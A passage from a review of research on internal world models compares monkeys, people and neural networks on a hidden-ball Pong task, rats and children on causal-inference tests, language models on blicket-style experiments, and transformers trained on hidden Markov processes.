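Twelve people each played the game with between 50 and 100 of the 200 combinations of starting position and velocity. Two monkeys played all 200 for juice. The monkeys did well in their first session with the rectangle. After practising on 50 of the combinations, they did just as well on their first attempts at the other 150. This makes memorisation unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a direct mapping, because the new combinations came from the same range as the old ones and a learned function can interpolate between examples.

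Because both methods can produce a good score, the researchers looked at where players went wrong. For each combination, they averaged how far too high or too low the paddle ended up. This gave 200 numbers, which they call an error vector. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) traces the general idea of studying errors to a 1963 proposal for "molecular psychophysics", which compares behaviour trial by trial instead of by overall accuracy. In image recognition, *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) notes that people can be equally accurate under two kinds of distortion, yet agree closely on their mistakes under one and hardly at all under the other.

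Error patterns are more informative than scores because far fewer computations can reproduce them. Two players who miss by 1 unit on average have the same score, even if one misses only steep shots and the other only shots that bounce. A model matches a player's error vector only if it misses the same shots, in the same direction and by similar amounts.

Comparing error vectors fairly requires two corrections. If two players both tended to leave the paddle too close to the middle, their errors would correlate for that reason alone. Rajalingham and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line that predicted the paddle's final position from the ball's, and used only each answer's deviation from that line. They also corrected for noise. For example, if two players' patterns correlate at 0.54, and the two halves of each player's own data correlate at 0.9 for one and 0.4 for the other, the corrected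 correlation is 0.54/√(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.9.

After these corrections, the monkeys' errors correlated with people's at 0.89. The researchers estimated a ceiling of 0.95 by comparing the original group with two more people, who played with a slightly shorter paddle. A weighted sum of the ball's initial position and velocity explained less than 5% of the variation in either species' errors. People and monkeys therefore probably play the game similarly, but this similarity alone doesn't show whether either species tracks the ball.

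### Networks that track and networks that need not

The researchers trained several hundred recurrent neural networks on the game, but did not train them to imitate people or monkeys. A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself at every time step, so it can keep information about a ball that is no longer visible. Most of the networks had only 10 or 20 memory cells. Their training data were compressed video frames from up to 212,480 combinations, excluding the 200 used for testing.

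All the networks learned to output where the paddle should be when the ball arrived, and one group learned only that. A second group also learned to output the ball's position while it was visible. The other two groups learned to output its position all the way to the paddle, one using the same outputs throughout and the other using separate outputs for the visible and hidden parts of its path.

These groups overlap, because a network that learns only to intercept the ball might do so by tracking it. The researchers therefore measured tracking the same way in every network. They trained a linear probe to recover the ball's position from the network's activations, and calculated the probe's average error while the ball was hidden.

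A network's performance at the game explained about 1% of the variation in how human-like its errors were, and almost none of the variation in how monkey-like they were. The probe's accuracy in recovering the ball's hidden position explained 36% of the variation in similarity to people and 39% in similarity to monkeys. These figures rose to 44% and 43% after the researchers controlled for performance.

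This comparison is better controlled than the one between simulators and image classifiers on block towers, because all the networks here are recurrent and learned the same game from the same kind of input. Still, more than half of the variation remains unexplained. A correlation of this size is too weak to support the paper's claim that *only* networks capable of simulating the ball captured the errors.

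One alternative explanation is that tracking matters only because it makes a network's activity smoother. A ball moves smoothly, so a network that has to report its position tends to have activity that changes slowly and without sharp turns. Earlier studies had found that activity in such networks resembles activity in primate brains. Rajalingham and colleagues therefore trained another set of networks to intercept the ball and to keep their activity slow and smooth, without having to report where the ball was. These networks made more human-like errors than networks trained only to intercept, but less human-like ones than networks trained to track the hidden ball. Across all the networks, the decodability of the hidden position explained 28% of the variation in human-likeness left unexplained by measures of smooth and simple dynamics.

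A harder problem, as with the block towers, is that a direct mapping could make the same errors. People and monkeys missed by more when the ball moved further up or down behind the rectangle. The researchers suggest that players run a noisy simulation biased towards the height at which they last saw the ball. For example, the simulation might use only 80% of the ball's vertical speed. A ball that rises 8 units while hidden would then seem to rise 6.4, an error of 1.6, whereas one that rises 2 units would give an error of 0.4. But a direct mapping that multiplied the whole rise by 0.8 would make the same errors on shots that don't bounce. The error patterns therefore favour tracking only over the direct mappings that these networks learned, not over every possible direct mapping.

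Eye movements suggest the same conclusion as the errors in Pong. In *Modeling Human Eye Movements with Neural Networks in a Maze-Solving Task* (2022), a network trained to simulate a ball moving through a maze produced more human-like eye movements than one trained only to solve the maze.

### When resemblance to people follows accuracy

Models that answer more like people are sometimes also more accurate. *Neural Foundations of Mental Simulation* (Nayebi, Rajalingham and colleagues, 2023) tested 41 models on short videos of falling, rolling and colliding objects. People and models had to predict whether two objects would touch. People were right 74% of the time, and the best models 61% to 63%. Across the models, accuracy correlated at about 0.87 with how closely the answers matched people's.

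The results may differ from those in Pong largely because the studies used different measures. The video study compared the models' answers with people's answers, including the correct ones. Since people are usually right, a more accurate model will usually agree with them more, whatever its method. In Pong, the researchers removed the part of each answer that followed from the ball's true final position, so a network could not seem human-like just by being right. Error patterns are evidence about a model's method only after this kind of correction.

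The models' accuracy on the videos also had no clear relationship to how well a linear readout could recover the hidden Pong ball's position and velocity from their activations. FitVid, which predicts future video frames pixel by pixel, was among the most accurate models on the videos, but in Pong it predicted that the ball would stay still.

### The same task, solved differently inside

Like the Pong networks, other networks can learn the same task but compute the answer differently. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that this can happen even when networks have the same design and training settings.

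Networks can also converge on one solution unless researchers push them away from it. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained networks to keep a running total of whichever of two noisy number streams a cue selected. All 40 networks with ordinary training found essentially the same solution. They stored the total as a position along a line of nearly stable states, where activity stays almost unchanged until new input moves it. Qian and Pehlevan then trained another network with a penalty if a weighted sum of its activations could predict those of an ordinary network. The penalty exempted activity that directly produces the output, since two networks that give the same answers must share it. The new network also learned the task, but it used oscillating activity, and a linear probe was worse at identifying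 which stream it was adding up.

This matters for Pong because the researchers measured tracking with a linear probe. A network that tracked the ball in a form the probe couldn't decode would wrongly appear not to track it.

A good probe score is more informative. Suppose a network stored only the ball's height and vertical speed when it disappeared, and the time elapsed since then. Before any bounce, the ball's current height is the stored height plus speed multiplied by time. A linear probe can't compute that product, because it only takes a fixed weighted sum of the three stored numbers. So if a linear probe can read the current height from a network's activations, the network must have done more than store the starting values and track time. But it could still have calculated each height afresh from the stored numbers instead of updating the previous one.

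The networks also encoded the ball's velocity while it was hidden, even though they were trained to output only positions. Networks with stronger velocity signals tended to play better (a correlation of 0.57) and to have a more decodable hidden position (0.41). A network needs velocity to move the ball forward when no new input arrives, but it would also need velocity to recalculate the position from the start, so this finding doesn't show which of the two the networks do either.

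### One readout for a ball in view and out of view

A decodable ball position is not "emergent" in Li and colleagues' sense in networks trained to report the hidden ball, but nobody trained the monkeys' neurons to report it. Rajalingham, Sohn and Jazayeri (2025), in *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, recorded from 1,889 neurons in two monkeys as they played 79 of the original combinations. The dorsomedial frontal cortex lies near the top of the brain, towards the front, and earlier research had linked it to timing and mental simulation.

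The researchers fitted a single linear readout of the ball's position to half of the combinations and tested it on the other half. The weights were the same at every moment, whether the ball was visible or hidden. The readout's estimates correlated with the ball's true position at 0.97 horizontally and 0.83 vertically, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the visible and hidden parts. The vertical result is more informative, because elapsed time alone could predict the horizontal position.

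Eye and hand movements are the most obvious confounds. The monkeys could look wherever they liked, and their gaze tended to stay fairly near the hidden ball. The neurons also carried information about the eyes, the hand and the time elapsed. But after the researchers used partial correlations to remove the contribution of each of these, the estimates still correlated with the ball's position at above 0.6. In a separate analysis of individual neurons, the ball's position and speed uniquely explained more variation than either eye or hand movements did. These corrections are statistical, and the researchers suggest that future experiments should have monkeys keep their eyes still while the ball is hidden.

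The analysis is also limited because it averaged each neuron's activity over many attempts and combined neurons from different sessions. If the brain's estimate jumped forward abruptly, at a different moment on each attempt, the average could still look like a smooth path. Showing that the estimate moves steadily on a single attempt would require recording many neurons at the same time.

Rajalingham and colleagues then compared the neurons with the networks they had built for the earlier study. For every pair of moments when the ball was hidden, they calculated how much the neurons' activity differed, and did the same for each network. A network resembles the brain if pairs of moments with similar activity in one also have similar activity in the other. Their simulation index, which measures how well a probe could recover the hidden ball, explained 52% of the variation in resemblance, while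 performance on the task explained 24%.

Three details make this result more convincing. The researchers built the networks before they recorded from any neurons, so they could not have adjusted them to fit the recordings. The relationship also held, though more weakly (R² = 0.31), among the networks trained only to intercept the ball, which were not trained to track it. More monkey-like play also cannot explain why the networks trained to report the hidden ball resembled the brain, because they missed by an average of 2.0 to 2.3 degrees of visual angle, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 for the other networks and about 0.8 to 1.0 for the monkeys.

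Models that had never seen Pong give similar results. Nayebi and colleagues tested two-part models on the same recordings. The first part, pretrained on large collections of images or video, turns each frame into a set of activations. The second, trained on unrelated scenes, predicts the next set from the previous ones, so it can continue after the ball disappears. With two of the video-trained first parts, the models scored 46% to 49% at predicting the neurons' activity. When the researchers removed the second part and held the activations at the last visible frame, the scores fell to 19% and 25%. Predictions from the ball's true position scored 51%, and those from its true position and velocity together scored 61%.

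Stepping forward in time therefore helps a model but isn't enough. Models that stepped forward from activations learned on still images scored no higher than 30%.

Brain imaging from another group also fits the simulation account. The Carney Institute for Brain Science (2024) at Brown University reports that when a monkey studied a still picture of a board to predict how a ball would fall through it, motion-sensitive areas of its brain responded as if it were watching the ball move.

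### Neurons that predict the endpoint early

About a quarter of a second after the ball started moving, while it was still in full view, a linear readout of the recorded neurons could already predict where it would end up better than chance. In every network, by contrast, the endpoint became decodable only gradually over the course of the attempt. One would expect a direct mapping to produce an early estimate of the endpoint like the one in the neurons.

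This early signal may matter for behaviour, because its errors correlated with those the monkeys later made with the paddle. But a readout could find the endpoint even if the brain never computes it, because neurons that represent the ball's current position and velocity already contain most of the information needed to predict it. To check this, the researchers decoded position and velocity, then predicted the endpoint from those. This worked nearly as well as predicting it directly, and they advise against reading too much into the small difference.

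If the early signal is real, the monkeys may be making a quick guess and then refining it by tracking the ball. That would fit the evidence that people mix simulation with shortcuts. It would also mean that finding the ball's tracked position in brain activity does not show that the paddle's movement depends on it.

Only changing the neurons' activity could show this, as Rajalingham and colleagues acknowledge for the early signal. In a cruder causal test, described in *Interception of visible and occluded ballistic trajectories*, Delle Monache, Paolocci and colleagues (2026) used magnetic pulses to disrupt parts of the brain in 13 people catching a ball in a simulated baseball scene. Pulses over MT/V5, an area that processes visual motion, altered how people intercepted the ball even when the pulses came after it had disappeared. MT/V5 therefore contributes to catching a hidden ball, but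 the pulses could have disrupted either tracking or a direct mapping.

A more decisive experiment would shift the represented position by a known amount. Suppose that, for the ball that disappears at height 14 and arrives at 18 after bouncing off the top wall, a researcher could alter the neurons' activity shortly before the bounce so that the readout moved up by 2 units. If the brain updates each position from the last and uses the result to move the paddle, the imagined ball would hit the wall sooner and come down further, so the paddle should end up 2 units lower, at 16. If the brain keeps recalculating the position from where the ball disappeared, or relies on an early guess about the endpoint, the paddle should still go to 18. If the intervention merely pushed the hand upwards, the paddle would end up above 18.

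## Seeing versus doing: causal tests on rats, children and language models

When a person causes an event directly, the event is not evidence of its usual cause. Researchers can therefore test for a causal model through behaviour alone by comparing what a subject expects after observing an event with what it expects after producing that event itself. Blaisdell and Waldmann (2011) give the example of a barometer in *Rational Rats*. Low air pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings storms, so a falling barometer is a good reason to expect a storm, unless someone has turned the needle by hand.

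Suppose the pressure is low on 20% of days. On those days the barometer reads low with probability 0.9, and a storm comes with probability 0.9. On other days both probabilities are 0.1. Storms therefore come on 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of days. If the barometer reads low, the probability that the pressure really is low is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69, so the probability of a storm, written p(storm | low reading), rises to 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1, or about 0.65. If a person forces the needle down, the probability of a storm, now written p(storm | do(low reading)), stays at 0.26. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) uses this distinction to define a causal model as any model that keeps actions separate from observations.

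A system that had learned only that low readings and storms go together would predict 0.65 in both cases. But a system that had already forced the needle down many times could pass the test without a causal model, because it could have learned a second association between its own action and ordinary weather. The test is therefore informative only if the subject has learned by watching and is now intervening for the first time. It also needs a control condition in which the first event does cause the second, because the subject should then expect the second event equally whether it observes the first or produces it.

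### Rats with a lever

*Causal Reasoning in Rats* (Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues, 2006) reports this test on 32 rats. Over six days, the rats saw a light that was followed sometimes by a ten-second tone and sometimes by sugar solution. In the earlier example, the light corresponds to the air pressure, the tone to the barometer and the sugar to the storm. A second sound, which always came together with sugar, served as the control because a rat could take it to be a direct cause of food.

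The researchers then put a lever in the cage for the first time. For some rats, each press played the tone. Each of these rats had a partner in another cage that heard the tone at the same moments, regardless of its own actions. The researchers measured how strongly the rats expected food by counting how often they poked their noses into the feeder during the tone. Rats that produced the tone themselves poked less than rats that merely heard it. Producing the second sound rather than merely hearing it made no difference. Blaisdell and colleagues concluded that the rats reasoned causally and that existing associative theories could not explain the result.

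The statistical evidence was thin. Blaisdell and colleagues excluded nine rats because of equipment failures or poor learning, and with the remaining 23 the main contrast between the two sounds was barely statistically significant. In a second experiment, the control was a causal chain, in which the tone preceded the light and the light preceded food. During the tone, pressing the lever reduced nose-poking after both kinds of training, which a causal model does not predict. The predicted contrast appeared only 10 to 20 seconds after the tone ended. That is when rats trained on the chain should have expected food, but rats trained on the common cause should have expected it during the tone.

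Another, much simpler explanation is that a rat busy with a lever can't have its nose in the feeder. Dwyer, Starns and Honey tested this in *"Causal reasoning" in rats* (2009) by repeating both experiments and recording how much the rats pressed the lever during the sounds. Across the conditions, nose-poking was low where lever-pressing was high. The researchers also failed to find the contrast the causal account depends on. In their version of the first experiment, pressing significantly reduced nose-poking during the control sound but not during the tone, the opposite of the original result.

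Blaisdell and Waldmann answered that if pressing interfered with nose-poking, the rats that pressed most should have poked least. They found no significant negative correlation between the two in their own data or in that of Dwyer and colleagues. Dwyer and Burgess (2011), in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?*, point out that a restless rat may both press and poke more, which would hide any competition between the two responses when rats in a group are compared. This seems right. But they concede that nobody had directly tested whether competition could explain the original contrast, in which pressing interfered with the response to one sound and not the other.

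In further experiments from Blaisdell's laboratory, Leising and colleagues (2008) found that nose-poking dropped the first time a rat pressed the lever. This is a problem for an associative account, because the rat had not yet had a chance to learn that tones it produced came without food. An unfamiliar click just before the tone did not reduce nose-poking the way a lever press did. But neither finding counts against competition between responses, because pressing a lever keeps a rat busy from the first press, while hearing a click does not. Only the contrast with a control condition can separate response competition from causal inference. Leising and colleagues replicated that contrast, but Burgess, Dwyer and Honey (2012), in *Re-assessing causal accounts of learnt behavior in rats*, did not. In their experiments, pressing a new lever reduced nose-poking equally after common-cause and causal-chain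 training. When they first taught rats that the lever could produce the tone, which ought to strengthen the causal inference, pressing it had no effect on nose-poking.

Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, think both sides are wrong. They replicated the basic effect with 20 rats, but recorded the rats' behaviour continuously, including before each press. Rats visited the feeder unusually often in the seconds before they pressed the lever and unusually rarely just afterwards. The partner rats, whose levers did nothing, showed much the same pattern around their own presses. Bowers and Timberlake suggest that a hungry rat grabs a lever much as it would grab prey, at a particular point in a sequence of feeding behaviour. If so, the drop in nose-poking partly reflects where the rat is in that sequence and is a poor measure of what the rat expects.

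They also object that the rats in the first experiment could see that the light was off. If the light causes both the tone and the food, then a tone heard while the light is off is no reason to expect food, even if the rats did not produce the tone. The objection is weaker against the second experiment, where the researchers removed the bulb before the test. The basic effect looks real, but the contrast that would make it evidence of causal reasoning has not replicated outside the laboratory that first reported it.

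### The blicket detector

Children can answer questions, so researchers don't have to infer their expectations from nose-poking, as they do with rats. In 2000, Gopnik and Sobel introduced the blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. Blickets need not look different from other objects, so being a blicket is a latent cause that a child can only infer from what the machine does.

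Researchers have tested an inference called backward blocking. Suppose one object in six is a blicket and a single blicket is enough to activate the machine. A child sees the machine light up when objects A and B are placed on it together. At least one of them must be a blicket. The prior probability of that was 1 − (5/6)² = 11/36, so the probability that B is a blicket rises from 1/6 to (1/6)/(11/36) = 6/11, or about 0.55. The child then sees A activate the machine alone. A must be a blicket, which is enough to explain the first result, so the probability for B falls back to 1/6, or about 0.17.

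The size of the fall depends on how common blickets are. If five objects in six are blickets, the same evidence raises the probability that B is a blicket to 0.86, then lowers it only to 0.83. In 2004, Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik varied how common blickets were before showing children this sequence, and found that four-year-olds' judgments about B varied accordingly.

Backward blocking is hard for traditional associative theories to explain. In those theories, an association changes only when its cue is present, but the child's opinion of B changes when B is not on the machine. Torresan and Baltieri (2024), in *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition*, report that rats show backward blocking too, and that later associative theories can accommodate it. Those theories need more sophisticated processing than the originals, and Torresan and Baltieri doubt that they should still be called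 associative. Backward blocking is therefore good evidence against the simplest kind of association, but it is not enough to determine whether a child has a causal model.

Interventions can distinguish causal structures that look the same to an observer. In 2007, Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour gave preschool children a toy with a switch and two gears that turn together. Gear A might drive gear B, B might drive A, or a motor might turn each of them separately, and all three look the same while both gears are in place. Removing one gear at a time distinguishes them. If B stops when A is removed, but A keeps turning when B is removed, then A drives B. The children could work out the structure from this kind of evidence.

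Children also gather such evidence without instruction. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), Kosoy and colleagues let children experiment freely with disjunctive blicket machines, which turn on with any one blicket, and conjunctive machines, which need all the blickets together. The children performed about 12 actions on average with either kind. This fits a 2014 finding by Lucas and colleagues that children learn conjunctive rules as readily as disjunctive ones when the evidence supports them, while adults tend to assume that one cause is enough.

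Adults may do badly partly because most experiments only let them watch. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) tested 306 adults on a machine with four objects, two of which were causes. They called the causes "nexioms" so that having heard of blickets would help participants less. People in one group chose their own tests. Those in a second group each watched the tests of someone in the first, and those in a third proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's. With a conjunctive rule, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched and 12% of those who saw mismatched results.

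The people who watched had the same evidence as those who acted, so acting can't have helped by providing better data. It presumably helped by letting people test whatever idea they had in mind at that moment. The third group's very low score is harder to interpret, since planning one test and then seeing the outcome of another may just be confusing.

Samiei and colleagues also found that people ran more tests with conjunctive rules (9.6 on average, compared with 6.4), which they attribute to the greater ambiguity of those rules. That ambiguity depends on how people test. Suppose A and B are the nexioms, and someone tests the four objects one at a time. Under a disjunctive rule, only A and B turn the machine on, which identifies both the nexioms and the rule. Under a conjunctive rule, all four tests fail, which leaves eleven possibilities, since the nexioms could be any set of two, three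 or four objects. Now suppose someone tests three objects at a time, leaving out a different one each time. Under a conjunctive rule, the machine fails only when A or B is missing, which identifies the nexioms and the rule. Under a disjunctive rule, it never fails, so the nexioms remain unknown. Conjunctive rules are therefore not inherently harder to discover, but they are harder for people who begin with single objects, as the average participant did.

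### Language models at the machine

The first blicket tests on language models used written stories. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) told GPT-3, an early large language model, that object A had turned the machine on and object B had not. GPT-3 answered that A was a blicket and B was not, and gave the correct reason. The question supplied all the evidence needed, and GPT-3 could not run a test of its own. Anyone who had read a few accounts of similar experiments would write the same answer, so it is very weak evidence of a causal model.

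Kosoy and colleagues set a harder task in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022). Their prompts described a striped machine with one kind of rule and a dotted machine with the other, then gave evidence about a new chequered machine and asked which it resembled. To answer, a learner had to apply a belief about kinds of machine, called an overhypothesis, to the new one. The study found that many methods available at the time had trouble generalising in this way. As before, the language models could not intervene. Text about earlier experiments could supply the general idea of the two rules, but the models still had to match the new evidence to one of them.

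LaMDA, a Google model of the same period, also did badly. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) tested it on written versions of many developmental experiments, and causal reasoning was its worst area. Its score on the simplest question about gears was about three times its best score on the conjunctive and disjunctive blicket tasks. The study suggests that such reasoning may require exploring the real world and "cannot simply be learned from language". But LaMDA could not explore during the test either, so its failure could have come from that, from its training or from its being a weak model.

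GX-Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, later let models choose their own tests in a text version of the blicket task, where they could put objects on the machine and see what happened. The models reliably identified disjunctive rules but struggled with conjunctive ones, even when the evidence was equally good. Their answers resembled those of adults more than those of children, and the researchers suspect that the models inherited this bias from text that adults wrote. They reduced the bias considerably by having a model list possible rules and eliminate those that the evidence contradicted.

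Samiei and colleagues gave six models the same nexiom task they gave their human volunteers. An answer counted as correct only if both the objects and the rule were right.

| | Conjunctive rule (% correct) | Disjunctive rule (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 67 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 92 | 100 |
| GPT-5 mini | 63 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 79 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33 | 100 |
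| o4-mini | 25 | 75 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4 | 46 |

GPT-5 beat the average adult on both rules. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models stayed below the "top" human participants with conjunctive rules, but they defined that group as people who got everything right, so no model could have surpassed it. Each model's percentage comes from 24 trials, but these were only six arrangements of nexioms, each repeated four times on a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. The percentages are therefore less precise than if they came from 24 different problems. Samiei and colleagues also write that models do not consistently gain from choosing their own tests, but they report no condition in which the models only watched, so they cannot support that claim.

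The basic task is becoming too easy. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (April 2026) uses the ordinary conjunctive and disjunctive rules only as baselines, because all of its agents solved them in every run. Models still differ on harder versions. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) uses more objects and a wider range of rules, and has models alternate between guessing and testing for 45 turns. It measures a model's bias towards confirming its guesses by comparing how often it tries combinations that fit its current guess with how often it tries combinations that do not. Models with less of this bias solved more of the problems.

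### What a model could have read

All these results could reflect contamination, meaning that a model's training text included the test or something close to it. Psychologists have published blicket experiments for more than 25 years, with the correct answers and often a discussion of the mistakes people make. *Separable Pathways* notes that models do worse on causal questions that are newer than their training data. Contamination would produce this pattern, but newer questions may also be harder in other ways.

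Contamination can supply an answer or a method. GPT-3 could have taken its answer almost directly from text. GPT-5 could not have learned from text which two of four objects would work in a particular trial, because the pair is set afresh each time and can be found only by testing. But it could easily have learned to vary one object at a time, that some machines need two objects together, and that people tend to overlook this. Renaming blickets "nexioms" does little to prevent this, since a capable model can recognise the experiment from its structure. A stronger test would use a rule that the literature rarely discusses, such as a machine that works only with an odd number of blickets.

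The blicket tasks also leave out the comparison that made the rat experiments interesting. None of these studies let a model observe a common cause producing its effects, then compared what the model expected after seeing one effect with what it expected after producing that effect itself. A model that tests objects and then reports which ones work has learned from its own interventions, but as with the barometer, it could do this by associating actions with outcomes. Even the missing comparison would be less informative for a language model than for a rat, because the model, unlike the rat, may have read that turning a barometer's needle does not bring on a storm.

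Some evidence suggests that models do more than repeat typical human answers. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) gave more than 20 models and human volunteers the same written causal problems and asked for probabilities. The models could not intervene. For most of them, a small causal network (a diagram of which variable influences which, with a strength for each influence) predicted the answers well, and predicted them better when the models reasoned in writing first. Most models also lacked the usual human biases, but they may have learned to avoid these errors from text, since textbooks explain how to reason correctly about causes. A causal network that describes a model's answers also need not exist inside the model, just as the noisy physics simulator could describe people's judgments of block towers without settling how people reached them.

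### Passing on knowledge and discovering it

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik give a general reason for doubting that success on such tests shows causal understanding. They compare language models to writing, printing and libraries, which pass on what people already know. But children also discover new things by acting on the world and revising their beliefs when the results surprise them. In one of their examples, a person needs to draw a circle without a compass. A ruler is more closely associated with a compass than a round-bottomed teapot is, but the teapot would do the job. The language models they tested were good at judging which objects belong together, but worse than people at choosing the object that would work.

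The nexiom results are some evidence against this view. When GPT-5 finds which objects activate a machine, it uses experiments to learn a causal fact that nobody had written down. Gopnik and colleagues could fairly reply that people invented the experiment, set out the possible actions and told the model what to look for, so only the last step was discovery. GPT-5's training also included trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so its success does not show that reading alone is enough. A model that noticed an unexplained regularity and devised its own way to investigate it would be much stronger evidence of the kind of discovery Gopnik and colleagues mean.

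Yildirim and Paul (2024), in *From Task Structures to World Models*, are more generous to language models. They grant them "instrumental knowledge", meaning knowledge that consists in being able to do certain tasks, and contrast this with people's worldly knowledge, which rests on structured models of objects and causes. They think the two can overlap. A network that must predict text with limited resources may recover part of a world model because doing so is efficient, but only as much as helps its tasks enough to justify the resources used. Yildirim and Paul therefore treat having a world model as a matter of degree.

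Goddu, Noë and Thompson replied in the same year in *LLMs Don't Know Anything*. They object that Yildirim and Paul treat language models as agents that know things, when they are better regarded as models, like a scientist's model of the weather. A weather model can be useful and accurate without knowing anything about the weather. They also argue that being able to predict does not give a system an understanding of causes.

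The first objection is largely about what "knowledge" should mean, and no score on a blicket task could settle it. The second rests on a mathematical argument. Barometer readings and storms can be correlated in the same way whether or not one causes the other. Lange and Kording stress that more data of the same kind does not remove this ambiguity, but that expert knowledge about which causes are plausible, or data from interventions, does. Text contains a great deal of both. A system that learns to predict reports of experiments is learning what happened when people intervened, even though it did not intervene itself. The argument from confounding is much stronger against a network trained only on records of barometer readings and storms than against one trained on text about them.

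This does not establish that a language model has the partial world model that Yildirim and Paul allow. A later section describes a proof that a system needs such a model to succeed across a wide enough range of goals, but a machine with four objects covers far less than that range. It is also unclear where the model would be. A system that reasons in writing can list the possible rules in its own text and cross them out one by one, as GX-Chen and colleagues had their models do. The list then records much of what the network would otherwise have to represent internally about the latent causes, so showing that the network does represent them internally would require finding them in its activations.

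## Hidden Markov processes: networks trained on sequences with known hidden causes

Looking for latent causes in a language model's activations is hard, partly because nobody has a complete list of the causes behind ordinary text. Some researchers therefore train networks on artificial sequences whose causes they chose. They usually generate these sequences with a hidden Markov process, which has a small number of hidden states. At each step, the process emits a visible symbol with probabilities that depend on its current state, then randomly stays in that state or moves to another. The network is trained to predict the next symbol from the previous symbols alone. Because the researchers know the process, they can calculate the exact probability an ideal observer would assign to each hidden state after any sequence, and compare these probabilities with the network's activations.

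### Updating a belief

Suppose a process has two hidden states, A and B, and stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. It emits "1" with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B, and otherwise emits "0". An observer who starts with even odds sees a "1". Bayes' rule gives the probability that the process was in state A:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

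The process may then have changed state, so the probability that it is in A now is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.68. The probability that the next symbol is another "1" is 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.3, or about 0.64.

The observer's probabilities for the hidden states are called a belief state. In general, let η be the belief state written as a row of numbers, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. After the observer sees x, the new belief is

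η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Order matters in this calculation. After "1" and then "0", the probability of A is 0.40, but after "0" and then "1" it is 0.51. An observer who only counted the symbols would miss this difference.

### A fractal in the activations

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. In their version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and each state emits one particular symbol with probability 0.85.

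A belief about three states is a set of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The corners represent certainty about one state, and the centre represents even odds. Each observed symbol moves the point towards the corner for the state most likely to produce it. Applying the same update to every point in the triangle produces a smaller, distorted copy of the triangle near that corner. Since any of the three symbols can follow any belief, the possible beliefs form a fractal made of three distorted copies of itself, each containing three smaller copies, and so on. This fractal is a much more specific prediction than the claim that a network has some information about the hidden state.

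The transformer had four layers, with 64 activations per position in each, and saw up to ten symbols at a time. For every possible sequence, the researchers calculated the correct belief and recorded the activations. They then used linear regression to fit a probe that predicted the belief's three probabilities from the final layer's activations. The predictions reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, so errors were typically around two percentage points or less.

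Several controls make it unlikely that the pattern is an artefact of the regression. The regression worked about as well when the researchers fitted it to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, it placed every sequence near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also appeared gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

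But Mess3 is a poor test of whether the network represents anything beyond its next prediction. In the two-state example, the chance of a "1" is 0.3 plus half the probability of A, so either can be easily calculated from the other. The same is true of Mess3, where a fixed linear formula converts the probabilities of the next symbol into the belief. Any network that predicts well must therefore produce an output from which the belief is easy to read, so the world model is not "emergent" in Li and colleagues' sense.

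### When the next symbol is not enough

Two beliefs can give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. One of Shai and colleagues' examples is a process that repeats "0", "1" and a random symbol. Suppose an observer starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle. After "01", the observer knows that the next symbol is the random one. After "10", the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed "0" or the fixed "1". In both cases, the next symbol has a 50% chance of being "0". But the symbol after that is certain to be "0" in the first case and has a 25% chance of being "0" in the second.

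A network that reads one symbol at a time and cannot access earlier ones has to store this difference to predict well later. A transformer may not have to, because it can still access the earlier symbols. Shai and colleagues therefore trained another transformer on a process that emits two random bits, then a third that is "1" only if the first two differ, and then starts again. An observer of this process can have 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol.

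A linear regression on all the transformer's layers together recovered these beliefs, but a regression on any single layer did not. The distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in the distances between the recovered ones, while distances between next-symbol predictions explained only 31%. The network had therefore kept distinctions that it did not need to predict the next symbol.

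This result is weaker than the one for Mess3 in some ways. The regression used at least four times as many activations and had far fewer distinct sequences to fit, which makes a good fit easier. Also, no part of a transformer takes input from all its layers at once, so the regression may have combined them into a belief that the network itself never forms. Still, even this regression could have failed. Shai and colleagues mention that another researcher built a transformer by hand that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

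### How the network computes the belief

These experiments found beliefs in the activations but did not test how the network calculates them. Bayes' rule calculates each belief from the previous one, whereas a transformer processes all the positions in a sequence in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined how a single-layer transformer calculates beliefs despite this difference.

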